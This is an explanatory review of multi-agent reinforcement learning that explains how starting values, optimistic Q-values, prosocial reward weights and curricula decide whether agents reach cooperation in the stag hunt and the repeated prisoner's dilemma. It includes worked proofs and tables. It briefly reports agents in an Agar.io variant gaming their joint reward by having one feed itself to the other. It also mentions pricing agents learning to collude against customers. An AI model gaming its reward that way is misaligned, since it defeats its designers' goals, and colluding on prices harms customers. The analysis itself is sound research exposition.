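# How starting conditions and curricula affect whether learning agents come to cooperate

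## Why the starting point can decide whether agents cooperate

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several programs, or agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent receives a numerical reward after it acts and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Because one agent's reward depends on what the others do, the agents can learn to cooperate and all do well, or learn to look after themselves and all do worse. In many games both outcomes are stable, so which one the agents reach can depend on where they start, even when the game and the learning rule are the same.

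Cooperation here means cooperation among the agents, which outsiders may not welcome. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025) study it in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* because of pricing software. When two rival sellers' programs both learn to keep prices high, the programs are cooperating, and customers pay more.

### How an agent learns, and what a learning partner changes

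An agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action given what it has observed, and learning is a gradual change in that rule. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, describe one of the standard methods, Q-learning. The agent keeps a table of Q-values, which are its estimates of the long-run reward from taking each action in each situation. It usually takes the action with the highest Q-value, but occasionally picks at random to keep learning about the alternatives. After each round, it moves the Q-value of the action it just took towards a new estimate based on the immediate reward and the rewards it expects to follow. A discount factor between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count relative to immediate ones. Policy gradient methods can do without the table and directly raise the probability of actions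 that brought more reward than expected.

The starting point has little effect on what a lone agent eventually learns in an unchanging environment. Given enough exploration and suitable settings, tabular Q-learning finds the best policy from any starting values, and a bad start only slows it down. That guarantee no longer holds when a second agent is also learning. In naive multi-agent learning, each agent maximises its own reward and treats the others as part of a fixed environment, but the others are changing their policies too, partly in response to that agent. The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) calls this the problem of non-stationarity, because the environment seems to change when only the other agents' policies have. *The Price of Paranoia* (Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues, 2026) points out that a partner that defects once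 while exploring looks exactly like one that has turned hostile, and an agent that mistakes exploration for hostility may set off a round of retaliation.

The usual candidate for the resting point of such a process is an equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. An equilibrium is not necessarily a good outcome, and a game can have several with very different rewards. In a cooperative equilibrium, the agents cooperate and all do better than in the equilibrium where they do not.

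### The stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma

Two small games run through nearly all of the research. In the stag hunt, two hunters each choose between a stag, which takes both of them to bring down, and a hare, which either can catch alone. Albrecht and colleagues use these payoffs, with the agent's reward first and its partner's second:

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
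| **Agent hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the partner hunts stag, the agent does best to hunt stag too, because it gets 4 instead of 3. If the partner hunts hare, the agent does best to hunt hare, because it gets 2 instead of 0. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are therefore equilibria, even when the agents meet only once. Both agents prefer the stag equilibrium, but hunting stag risks getting nothing, while hunting hare guarantees at least 2.

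In the prisoner's dilemma, two suspects choose between keeping silent (cooperating) and confessing (defecting). The same textbook gives the payoffs as losses:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | −1, −1 | −5, 0 |
| **Agent defects** | 0, −5 | −3, −3 |

In this game, an agent scores higher by defecting whatever its partner does: 0 rather than −1 if the partner cooperates, and −3 rather than −5 if the partner defects. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium when the game is played once, although both agents would prefer mutual cooperation.

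The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) distinguishes the prisoner's dilemma from the stag hunt by the order of four payoffs: R, the reward for mutual cooperation; T, the temptation to defect against a cooperator; P, the punishment for mutual defection; and S, the "sucker" payoff for cooperating alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, T > R > P > S, so each agent would abandon cooperation even if the other kept cooperating. If R is higher than T and S is still the lowest, the game is a stag hunt, and each agent would keep cooperating as long as the other did.

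Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma thus needs something added to the game, and the best-studied addition is repetition. If two agents play repeatedly with no known last round, each can make its behaviour depend on what the other did before, which is called conditional cooperation. The best-known example, tit-for-tat, cooperates at first and then copies the partner's previous move. Grim trigger, a harsher policy, cooperates until the partner defects and then defects for ever. With the payoffs above, an agent playing against grim trigger loses 1 in every round if it always cooperates. If it always defects, it loses nothing in the first round and 3 in every later round. Cooperating is therefore at least as good whenever the discount factor is one-third or more, so agents that care enough about the future can keep each other cooperating.

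To sustain cooperation in a repeated game, learning agents need some memory, because a policy that ignores the previous round cannot respond to a defection. They also must not know which round is the last. If they do, defecting is the better choice in that round, hence in the one before it, and so on back to the first.

Repeating the prisoner's dilemma makes cooperation possible but not inevitable, since defecting in every round is still an equilibrium. The encyclopedia cites a "folk theorem" that patient players can sustain equilibria with any share of mutual cooperation, from none to all. Repeating the stag hunt creates no better equilibrium than the single game already has, as Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) observe in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*. Agents in the stag hunt therefore need to reach an equilibrium that already exists, while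 in the prisoner's dilemma something must make cooperation stable before it makes sense to ask which starting points lead to it.

Learning agents may never settle at an equilibrium. Albrecht and colleagues describe a mathematical analysis of an idealised form of Q-learning. It predicts that the strategies of two agents in the prisoner's dilemma may keep changing chaotically, and that the agents may earn more on average than they would from mutual defection. A high rate of cooperation during training is therefore weak evidence that the agents have found a cooperative equilibrium.

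### Basins of attraction

When learning agents could settle into any of several equilibria, their starting point can decide which one they reach. This starting point, or initialisation, consists of the policies, value estimates or trust levels that the agents have when learning begins. The basin of attraction of an equilibrium is the set of starting points from which a given learning rule ends there. Two nearby starting points can lie in different basins, just as two balls released on either side of a ridge roll into different valleys. Even an equilibrium that every agent prefers can have a small basin, so that few starting points lead to it.

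Peysakhovich and Lerer explain the ridge in the stag hunt through beliefs. Each agent starts with an estimate of the chance that its partner will hunt stag, chooses the better action given that estimate, and revises the estimate after seeing what the partner did. If both start out confident enough, both hunt stag, which confirms their confidence, so they keep hunting stag. If both start out doubtful, both hunt hare, and seeing the other do so reinforces their doubt. When only one is confident, the outcome depends on the details of the learning rule.

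With the payoffs in the table, hunting stag earns more on average than hunting hare only if the chance that the partner hunts stag is above two-thirds. If the partner picks at random, hare earns 2.5 on average and stag only 2. So a seemingly neutral start, with both agents choosing at random, leads them towards hare. Albrecht and colleagues describe the same feedback in Q-learning, where early random play teaches each agent that stag earns less, and each agent's switch to hare lowers the other's average payoff from stag further.

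The picture of a ball settling into a basin simplifies learning in two ways. The ball's position combines the states of all the agents, so a designer who controls only one of them controls only part of the starting point. Real learning is also noisy, and random exploration can push a pair of agents out of the cooperative basin if they are near its edge. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue that this sensitivity extends beyond training. They suggest that small differences in when or how widely a firm deploys an AI system may tip the people and programs around it into a worse equilibrium, which may be difficult or impossible to leave. Theirs is a position paper, and it bases this claim on threshold models from the social sciences.

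### What a designer can set, and what a designer can stage

Some ways to encourage cooperation act only at the start of training. A designer can write the agents' starting policy by hand or use a warm start, which begins the main training from a policy already trained on something else. In Q-learning, the designer can also set the initial values in the Q-table by hand. Bertrand and colleagues note that this is harder with deep networks, because their initial estimates come from randomly chosen weights.

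A third thing to set is trust, an agent's running estimate of how likely its partner is to cooperate. In Ganguly and colleagues' method, this estimate moves a fixed fraction of the way towards 1 after each round if the partner cooperated, and towards 0 if it did not. The agent takes smaller learning steps when the estimate is near one-half, where the partner is hardest to predict. Estimates of 0.9 and 0.1 give steps of the same size, so the estimate serves more as a measure of the partner's predictability than of its goodwill. Reputation, unlike trust, is a record that other agents can see and act on.

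A starting value can affect the outcome long after its direct influence on the agent's estimate has faded. If each observation carries a weight of one-tenth, the initial trust level makes up only about 12 per cent of the estimate after twenty rounds. By then, though, the agent has acted twenty times on estimates influenced by that initial level, and its partner has learned from those actions.

Another aid is a curriculum, a planned sequence of games, rewards or partners that leads up to the target task. The games might begin with a small penalty for hunting stag alone and raise it step by step. The agent might train with reliable cooperators before less reliable ones, or in self-play, with copies of itself, before it meets strangers. The most common tool for adjusting rewards is prosociality, the weight that an agent puts on its partner's reward relative to its own. Peysakhovich and Lerer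 define it as a number between 0, for an agent that counts only its own reward, and 1, for an agent that counts only its partner's. A designer could start training with a weight of one-half and lower it to 0.

### Cooperative starts and optimistic starts

A cooperative start is different from an optimistic start. An agent with a cooperative start begins with a policy that already cooperates. Optimistic initialisation sets the agent's starting Q-values higher than the rewards it will at first receive, so that it tries other actions. The agent is optimistic about rewards and not necessarily about its partner's character.

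The clearest example is in the proofs of Bertrand and colleagues, where agents begin by defecting in every situation but still have optimistic value estimates. Suppose that endless mutual defection is really worth 10 to an agent, and that after a round of mutual defection it values defecting at 20 and cooperating at 15. The agent defects, and with each round its estimate for defection falls toward 10. Once that estimate drops below 15, the agent switches to cooperation without any random exploration. If its estimate for cooperation had started at 5, the estimate for defection would have settled at 10 and the agent would never have tried cooperating.

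Optimism pushes an agent away from whatever it is currently doing, and what it does after the switch depends on what it then experiences. If an agent starts out cooperating but has inflated values for both actions, it may soon try defecting. Without optimism, an agent that starts out cooperating already does the right thing, but a few bad rounds may be enough to make it stop. Optimism is also useful only up to a point, because wildly inflated values take a long time to correct.

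Some papers also use "optimistic" to describe a learning rule that ignores or plays down bad outcomes throughout training. This leniency changes how agents learn, whereas optimistic initialisation changes only where they start.

### Testing whether an aid works

An ablation repeats the same training without one element to see what that element contributed. If agents with a cooperative start end up cooperating in most runs, and otherwise identical agents with a random start seldom do, the start made the difference. Much of what happens early in training depends on chance, so a single run proves little, and a better measure is the share of many runs that end in cooperation. Even a well-controlled ablation doesn't show whether cooperation would last without continued support.

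Withdrawal means removing an aid after agents have trained with it and letting them continue learning. If they keep cooperating, their cooperation no longer depends on the aid. But this doesn't show that the aid was ever needed, since the agents might have come to cooperate without it. Ganguly and colleagues similarly distinguish discovering cooperation from retaining it, and count cooperation as retained only if an agent's probability of cooperating stays at or above the critical level throughout a stretch of training. The length of that stretch matters because a slow collapse can look like stability in a short test.

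The stag hunt gives more reason than the prisoner's dilemma to expect cooperation to survive once an intervention is withdrawn. If agents in the prisoner's dilemma above weigh their partner's reward equally with their own, cooperating earns −1 against a cooperator and −2.5 against a defector, while defecting earns −2.5 and −3 respectively. Cooperation is then the better choice whatever the partner does. Once the prosocial weight is removed, defecting again earns each agent more, so cooperation is likely to break down unless the agents have meanwhile learned to cooperate conditionally. In the stag hunt, agents that already hunt the stag together have no reason to stop when the weight is removed, though noise may still disrupt their cooperation. An initialisation cannot literally be withdrawn, because the designer supplies it only before learning begins. The equivalent test for a starting policy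 is to keep training on each agent's own reward and see whether cooperation declines.

Do cooperative starting policies, optimistic values, high initial trust, pretraining and staged training help agents reach cooperative equilibria, and what do the agents lose when these aids are missing or end? Proofs can cover every starting point, but only for small games and exactly specified learning rules. Simulations that vary the starting point can cover richer settings, but they test only the cases that somebody chose to run. Training interventions with a control group come closest to what an engineer would do. Experiments with language models are more complicated because these models have already learned from a great deal of human writing about cooperation, so they never start from a blank policy.

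## Proofs for the stag hunt: how many starting points lead to cooperation

The stag hunt is simple enough that we can calculate exactly how many starting points lead to cooperation. The game's four payoffs determine how likely a partner must be to hunt stag before an agent does better by hunting stag too, and the number of starting points depends on that threshold. When hunting stag alone has a much lower payoff than hunting hare, very few starting points lead to cooperation.

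### The threshold for hunting stag

Let a be what each agent gets when both hunt stag, b what an agent gets for hunting hare while its partner hunts stag, c what it gets for hunting stag alone, and d what each gets when both hunt hare. In a stag hunt, a > b ≥ d > c. Against a partner that hunts stag with probability p, an agent earns pa + (1 − p)c on average by hunting stag and pb + (1 − p)d by hunting hare. Hunting stag therefore pays when

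p(a − b) > (1 − p)(d − c).

The difference a − b is what the agent gains by hunting stag if its partner does too, and d − c is what it loses if its partner does not. Write e for the ratio of the gain to the loss, (a − b)/(d − c). The two sides are equal when pe = 1 − p, so the threshold is

p* = 1/(1 + e).

With the payoffs in the previous section, the gain is 1 and the loss is 2, which gives the threshold of two-thirds found there. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, study riskier versions with a = 4, b = 3, d = 1 and a negative c. If c is −10, the gain is still 1 but the loss is 11, so e is 1/11. That makes p* 11/12, or about 0.917, so an agent should hunt hare even if it is 90 per cent sure that its partner will hunt stag.

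*Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang, 2026) gives the standard definitions of payoff dominance and risk dominance. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if both agents earn more in it than in the other, as they always do in the stag equilibrium. The stag equilibrium is also risk-dominant if a − b is greater than d − c, which puts p* below one-half. Equivalently, the risk-dominant action is the better reply to a partner that picks at random. In the games of Tang and colleagues, stag is payoff-dominant and hare is risk-dominant.

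### From the threshold to the size of the basin

Suppose each agent's policy is a single number, its probability of hunting stag, and each agent adjusts it by following the gradient of its own average reward. For an agent whose partner hunts stag with probability q, the gradient is (a − b + d − c)(q − p*). The agent therefore raises its probability of hunting stag while q is above the threshold p* and lowers it while q is below. If both agents start below p*, both probabilities fall until the agents always hunt hare.

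At least one agent must therefore start above p* for the pair to cooperate. If the two starting probabilities are independent and uniformly random between 0 and 1, both lie below p* with probability (p*)², so the agents come to cooperate with probability at most 1 − (p*)². Tang and colleagues prove this as Theorem 1 for e between 0 and 1, where hare is risk-dominant.

The bound is loose because it counts every start with one agent above the threshold as a possible success, and most of those starts fail. If one agent begins with a 0.95 probability of hunting stag and the other with 0.5, the first agent's probability falls while the second's rises, and the first drops below the threshold long before the second reaches it. In *Beating Price of Anarchy and Gradient Descent without Regret in Potential Games*, Sakos, Leonardos and colleagues (2024) derive a formula for the exact boundary between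 the stag and hare basins. For gradient learning, the boundary is a straight line on which the two agents' probabilities of hunting stag add up to 2p*. Starts above the line end in stag, and those below it end in hare. When p* is at least one-half, the stag basin makes up 2(1 − p*)² of all starting points.

| Payoff for hunting stag alone (c) | Threshold p* | Upper bound on cooperation | Exact share under gradient learning |
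|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.857 | 26.5% | 4.1% |
| −10 | 0.917 | 16.0% | 1.4% |
| −20 | 0.955 | 8.9% | 0.41% |
| −50 | 0.981 | 3.8% | 0.07% |
| −100 | 0.990 | 2.0% | 0.02% |

An engineer could restart training until a pair cooperates. Tang and colleagues note that the number of restarts must grow at least in proportion to 1/e. The exact boundary implies faster growth, roughly with the square of 1/e. The engineer would need about 72 attempts on average when c is −10, and about 5,200 when it is −100.

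Choosing the starting point takes much less effort. With c at −10, two agents that both begin with a 0.95 probability of hunting stag end up hunting stag every time. A designer who controls only one agent can have it begin by always hunting stag, but the pair will still fail unless the partner starts above 0.833, as one in six uniformly random partners would. Assuming uniformly random starts is optimistic, because a newly initialised neural network usually gives both actions similar probabilities. That puts both agents near one-half, well inside the hare basin in every game in the table.

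Tang and colleagues also trained agents on the game with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy gradient method. They set c to −5, −20, −50 and −100 and ran each version ten times. The agents rarely reached the stag equilibrium, and they reached it less often as c fell. Ten runs are too few to measure shares as small as those in the table, but the decline agrees with the theory. Showing each agent what both had done in the previous round did not help either. In a ten-round version with this memory and c at −50, the pair earned 20 points in total, the same as two agents who hunt hare every round. Hunting stag together every round would have earned them 80. Tang and colleagues' remedy was to train agents on randomly altered payoffs.

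The size of the basin also depends on the learning rule. Sakos and colleagues compare gradient learning with replicator dynamics, in which an action that does better than average spreads in proportion to how common it already is. They prove that, in symmetric two-action games like this one, gradient learning gives the better average outcome only if the payoff-dominant equilibrium is also risk-dominant. Replicator dynamics therefore does slightly better in risky stag hunts. With c at −10, its stag basin covers about 2 per cent of starting points, compared with 1.4 per cent for gradient learning.

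### How prosociality enlarges the basin

Instead of moving the starting point, a designer can move the boundary. Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that the basin of the stag equilibrium grows as either agent puts more weight on its partner's reward. If that weight is w, the agent's threshold becomes

p* = ((d − c) − w(b − c)) / ((a − b) + (d − c)).

Because b is greater than c, any increase in w lowers the threshold. Unlike a selfish agent, a prosocial agent considering a switch from stag to hare counts the loss to a partner left hunting stag alone, so hunting hare no longer looks safe.

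With c = −10 again, an agent that weighs its own and its partner's rewards equally still values joint stag hunting at 4 and joint hare hunting at 1, but it values both mismatched outcomes at −3.5, the average of −10 and 3. Its threshold falls from 0.917 to 0.375, which makes stag the risk-dominant choice. If both agents are prosocial, the stag basin under exact gradient learning grows from 1.4 per cent of starting points to 72 per cent. If only one agent is prosocial, the stag basin covers 25 per cent, and its boundary is the line on which the two agents' probabilities of hunting stag add up to the sum of their thresholds.

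Under the second half of the theorem, the agents learn to cooperate from any starting point if just one of them has a high enough weight. At w = (d − c)/(b − c), which is about 0.85 in the example, hunting stag is at least as good for that agent whatever its partner does. That agent therefore learns to hunt stag, and its partner, even if entirely selfish, then does best to join it. Peysakhovich and Lerer extend this result to symmetric two-player games with more actions, provided that every pair of actions forms a stag hunt and that both agents choose the same action in every equilibrium without random play.

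### Experiments with prosocial agents

Peysakhovich and Lerer tested the theorem with policy gradient agents that were either selfish or prosocial, meaning they weighed both players' rewards equally. In their two-player game, hunting stag together paid 2 and hunting hare always paid 1, while the payoff for hunting stag alone varied. Selfish pairs did poorly when hunting stag alone paid badly. Making one agent prosocial helped almost as much as making both prosocial, but neither guaranteed cooperation, which is consistent with the theorem. Since b equals d in this game, an agent would hunt stag whatever its partner did only if it ignored its own reward completely. Equal weighting therefore makes more starting points lead to cooperation, but not all of them.

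With five agents, the effect of making one agent prosocial depended on which agents played each other. On a star network, where four agents each play only with a fifth at the centre, making the central agent prosocial greatly increased the chance that the whole group hunted stag. On a fully connected network, where every agent plays with every other, one prosocial agent had little influence. Each agent there responds to four others, so one reliable partner may not raise the share of stag hunters above the level at which the agent would hunt stag too.

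Prosociality failed most clearly in the weak-link game. Five players each choose an effort level from 0 to 5. The lowest effort in the group determines how much everyone receives, and each player's own effort reduces their payoff. Everyone choosing the same level is an equilibrium, and the best equilibrium is everyone choosing 5. Even when all five agents were prosocial and the reward for joint effort was high, they coordinated poorly. This is probably because an agent that raises its effort while someone else's remains lower reduces its own payoff and benefits nobody, so caring about the others gives it no reason to try.

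Peysakhovich and Lerer then moved to games in which agents had to learn sequences of actions with neural networks. Three took place on a five-by-five grid:

- In Markov Stag Hunt, the agents could collect plants worth 1 point or catch a stag together for 5 points each, but an agent that met the stag alone lost points.
- In Harvest, an agent could pick a young plant for 1 point or wait until it matured, when picking it gave both agents 2 points.
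- In Escalation, the agents scored by stepping together onto a series of marked squares, and an agent whose partner broke the streak paid a penalty that grew with its length.

The fourth, Escalation Pong, adapted the Atari game so that both players earned a point for each hit. If one player dropped the ball, the other lost points, and the loss was larger the longer the rally had lasted.

Prosocial agents generally did better in all four games, and riskier versions led to less cooperation. The gains were smallest in Markov Stag Hunt and in the riskiest versions of Harvest. A larger basin is of little use if agents never find the cooperative outcome while exploring. One prosocial agent was enough to help in Harvest, because agents moving at random often came across mature plants and could learn that waiting brought more reward. It made little difference in Markov Stag Hunt, where the stag chased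 the nearest agent. During early exploration, that agent usually met the stag alone and learned to keep away. When Peysakhovich and Lerer made the stag run away instead, the agents almost never landed on it together by chance, so they never learned to hunt it.

Tang and colleagues found another kind of failure in a simplified version of the online game Agar.io, where players control cells that grow by eating smaller ones. Two agents could hunt together, but the larger could also eat its partner. When losing mass carried a penalty, training both agents on their equally weighted joint reward raised the number of cooperative hunts from about 0.5 to 2.2 per episode. Without the penalty, the same training left the number at about 0.03, because the agents had found that they could raise their joint reward more easily by having one feed itself to the other than by hunting together.

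Rewarding agents for collective success in other tasks may not make them more willing to risk cooperating in a stag hunt. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes language models trained on collective rewards and reports how a smaller one, Avalon-M1-Mini, behaved in separate cooperation tests. In a three-round stag hunt, the share of agents choosing stag fell from 98 to 56 per cent as training progressed, and their reasoning increasingly cited the safety of the guaranteed payoff. This does not contradict the theorem, which concerns agents that learn the stag hunt itself with each other's payoffs added to their own.

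Prosociality also has drawbacks, even where it works. Peysakhovich and Lerer note that adding a partner's reward can make an agent's own learning signal noisier, which slows its learning. If the partner cannot adapt, a prosocial agent may keep hunting stag alone when it would do better to act selfishly.

### Other ways to move the boundary

Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026) enlarged the stag basin without changing the game's payoffs. In *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, they had each agent take into account how its present behaviour would change what its partner learned next. They started pairs of agents from every point on a 21-by-21 grid of stag probabilities. Ordinary policy gradient led to cooperation from 27.0 per cent of the grid and the partner-aware method from 42.6 per cent. All the added starting points lay near the old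 boundary, and none of the original ones were lost. In an ablation with 100 runs per version, agents that considered only their own future learning did no better than ordinary ones, while agents that considered only their partner's future learning got the full benefit.

Shcherbinin and colleagues also tried switching the correction off partway through training. Agents cooperated in 42.5 per cent of 80 runs, compared with 41.25 per cent when the correction stayed on and 31.25 per cent when it was never used. As expected in a stag hunt, cooperation survived the withdrawal. The method did not transfer convincingly to neural networks. In a cooking game that requires two agents to work together, the typical run scored zero under every version of the algorithm, and the apparent advantage of partner-aware learning came from one exceptional run out of 25.

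*Metric-Based Equilibrium Selection in Noncooperative Differentiable Games* (Mahesh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and removes the hare basin. In its stag hunt, each agent chooses a degree of commitment to the stag. Ordinary gradient learning reached the stag equilibrium from 36 of 81 starting points and the hare equilibrium from the other 45. Mahesh and colleagues then rescaled and redirected the agents' learning steps so that both equilibria stayed where they were but small departures from hare grew instead of dying out. With this change, all 81 starting points led to stag. The method requires knowing both equilibria in advance and linking the two agents' updates. Mahesh and colleagues prove that, in this game, the agents cannot get the same result if each rescales only its own steps.

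Attitudes to risk also shift the threshold. Mohammadi and colleagues analyse agents that give extra weight to good outcomes (risk-seeking) or bad ones (risk-averse). In a stag hunt where b is greater than d, the threshold falls towards 0 as agents become more risk-seeking and rises towards 1 as they become more risk-averse. The risk parameter in their formula is 0 for neutral agents and positive for risk-seeking ones. Setting it to 0.5 in the c = −10 example lowers the threshold from 0.917 to 0.36, about as much as equal weighting of rewards does.

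Mohammadi and colleagues mainly study large groups whose members occasionally make mistakes. Over a long enough time, enough members will make mistakes at once to move the group out of either basin, which can erase the effect of where it started. Earlier work showed that risk-neutral groups often end up spending nearly all their time at the risk-dominant equilibrium. Sufficiently risk-seeking groups settle on the payoff-dominant one instead. In a risky stag hunt, a group that starts out cooperating may therefore eventually stop, although this can take an extremely long time if the group is large.

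Members that never change their behaviour can have a more lasting effect. *Modeling Decision-Making with Will for Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2026) analyses a population stag hunt in which some members always cooperate and others always defect. If the committed cooperators alone exceed the tipping point, no starting point leads the remaining members to defect. Similarly, if there are enough committed defectors, no starting point leads the remaining members to cooperate.

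### Why the calculation does not carry over to the prisoner's dilemma

The basin calculation assumes two agents with two actions each, no memory of earlier rounds and exact gradients. Real agents estimate their gradients from a limited number of rounds, and when an agent loses 100 by hunting alone, one unlucky round can outweigh many small gains. Adding actions can also change the basins, even if no equilibrium uses them, because agents try them while learning. Leaving out memory matters less here than elsewhere, because the best equilibrium of the stag hunt does not require it.

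The formula does not apply to the prisoner's dilemma played once. In that game a − b is negative, so no value of p makes cooperation the better choice and there is no cooperative basin.

Repeating the game can create a cooperative equilibrium, but a single probability is then not enough to describe an agent's policy. Even an agent that remembers only the previous round needs five probabilities, one for its first move and one for each of the four combinations of moves the pair could have just made. Two agents that start by always cooperating, the ideal start in a stag hunt, never respond to defection, so each has an incentive to learn to defect.

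Mahesh and colleagues applied gradient learning to a repeated prisoner's dilemma with an added reward for randomness. They found two stable outcomes, in each of which one agent cooperated more and the other earned more, but no separate equilibrium of mutual cooperation at the settings they used. In the repeated game studied by Shcherbinin and colleagues, ordinary policy gradient reached cooperation in 8 per cent of runs, and partner-aware learning in 32 to 37 per cent.

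Proofs are still possible, but they have to track whole policies. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (2026) studies an idealised learning rule in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a limited set of starting policies. It proves that, for discount factors within a certain range, the basin of grim trigger contains between one-sixteenth and three-quarters of the starting configurations, whatever the learning rate.

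## Proofs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma: what optimistic starting values do

Optimistic starting Q-values can lead agents out of mutual defection in the repeated prisoner's dilemma by getting them to try cooperation. In the proof by Bertrand and colleagues, the agents then pass through an unstable policy, and whether they get past it depends on the starting values of a few particular Q-values.

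### The game and the update rule

Each agent remembers only the last round, so it can face four situations. CC means both agents cooperated in that round, and DD means both defected. CD means the agent cooperated while its partner defected, and DC means the reverse. The agent can cooperate (C) or defect (D) in each situation, so it keeps eight Q-values. For example, Q(DD, C) is its estimate of the long-run reward from cooperating after a round of mutual defection.

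Written as a formula, the Q-learning update described earlier is:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)]

Here s is the situation the agent was in, a the action it took, r the reward it received and s′ the situation it is in now. The term max Q(s′, ·) is the higher of its two estimates for the new situation, and γ is the discount factor. The expression in square brackets is the gap between the new estimate and the old one, and the step size α sets how much of that gap the agent closes.

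The payoffs in the experiments depend on one number, g, between 1 and 2. Each agent gets 2g if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 + g and the cooperator gets g. Bertrand and colleagues mostly set g to 1.8, which makes these payoffs 3.6, 2, 3.8 and 1.8. This is a mild prisoner's dilemma, since an agent gains only 0.2 by defecting against a cooperator. With their discount factor of 0.6, cooperating together for ever is worth 3.6/(1 − 0.6) = 9 to each agent, and defecting together for ever 2/(1 − 0.6) = 5.

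### Three stable policies and a stepping stone

In *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, Usui and Ueda (2021) found that three of the policies that remember one round and never randomise are the best reply to themselves. The table adds lose-shift, the unstable policy in the proof.

| Policy | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | Can be stable? |
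|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | Defect | Defect | Defect | Defect | Yes |
| Grim trigger | Cooperate | Defect | Defect | Defect | Yes |
| Pavlov | Cooperate | Defect | Defect | Cooperate | Yes |
| Lose-shift | Defect | Defect | Defect | Cooperate | No |

Pavlov cooperates whenever both agents made the same move in the previous round. It is also called "win-stay, lose-shift" because the agent repeats its move after either of the two higher rewards and changes it after either of the two lower ones. If one of two Pavlov agents defects by mistake, both defect in the next round and then both cooperate again. Two grim-trigger agents never return to mutual cooperation after such a mistake.

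That one round of mutual defection is enough to deter defection here. An agent that defects against a Pavlov partner gets 3.8, then 2, then 3.6 in every later round, for a discounted total of 8.24. Continuing to cooperate is worth 9. Without exploration, Pavlov is stable if the discount factor exceeds (T − R)/(R − P) in the earlier payoff notation, which is only 0.125 in this game.

Tit-for-tat is missing from the list because it is not always the best reply to itself. If one of two tit-for-tat agents has just been exploited, its partner will cooperate next, so the agent could restore mutual cooperation, worth 9 to it, by cooperating too. Under tit-for-tat the agent retaliates instead, and the two then take turns exploiting each other, which is worth about 7.6 to the agent.

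Two lose-shift agents alternate between mutual defection and mutual cooperation. This alternation is worth 7.5 to an agent about to cooperate, but that agent would get 7.8 by always defecting against its lose-shift partner. Lose-shift is therefore not an equilibrium, though agents can learn it before they reach one.

### From always defecting to Pavlov

The simplest version of the theorem has no random exploration, and both agents act on a single shared Q-table. They always make the same move, so the only situations that arise are CC and DD. Suppose that they start in DD with a step size of 0.1 and these estimates:

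| | Defect | Cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| **After DD** | 7 | 6 |
| **After CC** | 8.5 | 8 |

The agents defect at first because Q(DD, D) starts at 7, which is higher than the value of 6 for cooperating. Each round of mutual defection moves Q(DD, D) towards 5. After 17 rounds it has fallen just below 6, so the agents cooperate.

The agents have now reached lose-shift, because defecting still has the higher Q-value after CC. They alternate between cooperating and defecting, and Q(CC, D) falls towards 6.5, the value of defecting after CC if the pair keeps alternating. After two cycles it is 7.99, just below Q(CC, C), which is 8. The agents then cooperate after both DD and CC, so their policy is Pavlov, and Q(CC, C) climbs towards 9. It takes them 21 rounds to reach lasting cooperation.

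During those rounds, neither agent ever defects alone, so neither receives the reward of 3.8 for exploiting a cooperator or the punishment that would follow. Q(CC, D) falls because both agents defect at once. Pavlov's rule of defecting after a mismatch is left over from the original always-defect policy. The agents therefore end up with a policy that deters defection without having learned that it does.

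### What each condition on the starting values does

The theorem requires an initial policy of always defecting and several inequalities, which Bertrand and colleagues group into three numbered items in their Assumption 3.1. Three of the inequalities correspond to the stages of the example.

| Condition | Threshold here | If the condition fails |
|---|---|---|
| Q(DD, C) > P/(1 − γ) | 5 | The agents defect for ever |
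| Q(CC, C) > R/(1 − γ) − (R − P)/(1 − γ²) | 6.5 | The agents can get stuck in lose-shift |
| Q(CC, C) < R/(1 − γ) | 9 | The agents may return to defection after reaching Pavlov |

The threshold of 5 is the value of endless mutual defection. The corresponding threshold in the lose-shift stage is 6.5, the value of alternating between mutual defection and mutual cooperation. Starting with defection, each agent receives 2, 3.6, 2, 3.6 and so on, which is worth (2 + 0.6 × 3.6)/(1 − 0.36) = 6.5. If Q(CC, C) starts at 6 in the example, Q(CC, D) stops falling before it reaches 6, so the agents cooperate in every other round forever. They average 2.8 per round, compared with 3.6 under constant mutual cooperation.

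The upper limit of 9 is the true value of lasting cooperation. If Q(CC, C) starts above 9, cooperating lowers it, possibly below Q(CC, D), and the agents defect again. Such relapses can be temporary. If Q(CC, C) starts at 10 and Q(CC, D) at 10.2, with the rest of the example unchanged, the agents relapse three times, for one round each, before they cooperate for good.

Assumption 3.1 also requires Q(DD, D) to start below Q(CC, C), and Q(DD, C) to start below 6.5. The proof uses the first requirement to show that agents do not return from lose-shift to always defecting. The second matters less, since the agents in the example still reach Pavlov if Q(DD, C) starts at 7 and Q(DD, D) at 7.5. Bertrand and colleagues report that agents did not reach Pavlov in the plotted runs that broke one of the three numbered conditions. However, the update rule shows that the conditions are sufficient but not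 all necessary.

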